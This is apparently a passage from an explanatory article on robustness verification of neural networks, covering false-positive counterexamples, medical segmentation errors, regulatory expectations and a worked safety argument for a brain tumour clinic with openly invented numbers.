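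In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues counted how often counterexamples are false positives. They ran α,β-CROWN on classifiers of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Because experts could not judge thousands of images, they used an ensemble of other classifiers instead, with nine for digits and thirteen for objects. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if about 30% of the ensemble agreed with the tested network's label for it.

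By this measure, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) for the first digit network were false positives, as were 12 of 615 (2.0%) for the first object network. The paper presents these percentages as results for the whole benchmarks, but its tables give 5.7% over all the digit runs and 3.4% over all the object runs.

A manual check of the two first networks showed that the ensemble was a poor substitute for a person.

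| | Digits | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, confirmed by hand | 35 | 8 |
| Further false positives found by hand | 44 | 27 |
| False positives by hand, in total | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The ensemble missed more than half of the false positives among the digits and three quarters of those among the objects. The paper's figure of 12.86% for the digits doesn't match its counts. Even so, most counterexamples were real errors.

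A false positive can still point to a fragile region, where a slightly different change causes a real error. Afzal and colleagues found some evidence for this when they repeated the search on the first digit network and set the verifier to accept any label in the ensemble's set of possible labels for the original image. The number of images with a genuine counterexample rose from 616 to 660, so the verifier had found a real error near roughly 44 images whose first counterexample was a false positive. Grese and Pasareanu add that counterexamples help developers understand a network and can be used to retrain it.

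Depth inside the organ helps distinguish a segmentation error from normal variation between experts. Experts disagree about the outermost few millimetres of the brainstem, so a target voxel at its surface may be within that variation, but one 10 mm inside is an error by any expert's contour.

Even a genuine violation may not harm the patient. *Deep-learning magnetic resonance imaging-based automatic segmentation for organs-at-risk in the brain* reports that variations in automatic organ contours had minimal impact on the dose distribution. That finding applies to organ contours, not to false islands of target like those Poel and colleagues studied. Recalculating the treatment plan with the counterexample's mask would show whether a particular violation matters.

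### What medical-device rules ask for

Regulators ask for evidence of safety but largely let manufacturers choose the method. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Manufacturers must also, where appropriate, guard against inputs designed to cause errors. The Act does not require formal verification. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends testing on data kept separate from development and reporting results for subgroups of patients. FDA guidance is not binding, so it could not require a proof.

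In medical device quality standards, "verification" means providing objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements. Test results can provide that evidence, so a manufacturer that calls its software "verified" isn't necessarily claiming a mathematical proof.

### A worked safety argument

An assurance argument links a safety claim to its evidence and states the assumptions that link depends on. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 brain tumour patients a year and wants to claim that its tumour outlines almost never extend into the brainstem. All the results in this example are invented.

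| Evidence | Result | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | No overlap in 300 past patients | With 95% confidence, at most 1% of similar patients have an overlap |
| Search | Four realistic counterexamples, all with tumours within 5 mm of the brainstem | Identifies patients who need closer review |
| Proof | Constraint proved for brightness shifts of up to 5% around 285 of the 300 scans | For these scans, such a shift cannot cause an overlap |
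| Check on each mask | Finds every overlap with the contour in use | Catches network errors if the contour is right |
| Human review | A doctor inspects the tumour outline and the brainstem contour | Can catch errors in both |

Testing allows for up to ten overlaps a year. Suppose the brainstem contour leaves out the affected area in one case in twenty, so the automatic check misses it, and the doctor then overlooks one such error in five. The expected number that reaches treatment planning is

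10 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 0.1 per year

or one every ten years.

The proof supports the first of these three numbers but supplies none of them. The test result applies to scans like those in the test, and a scanner's brightness may drift over the years. The proof shows that, for 285 of the 300 patients, a drift of up to 5% would not have produced an overlap. It gives no such assurance for the other 15 patients, or for changes in the scanner's noise or contrast.

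The calculation also assumes that the three errors are independent, and they may not be. A tumour that presses against the brainstem can blur the border between them, which makes the scan harder for the network, for whoever draws the contour and for the reviewer. If the contour and the reviewer each fail in half of these cases, the expected number is

10 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2.5 per year

which is 25 times as high. No proof about the network can settle which figure is closer to the truth. The clinic could find out by having several doctors independently outline and review a sample of patients with tumours near the brainstem, starting with the four that the search identified.
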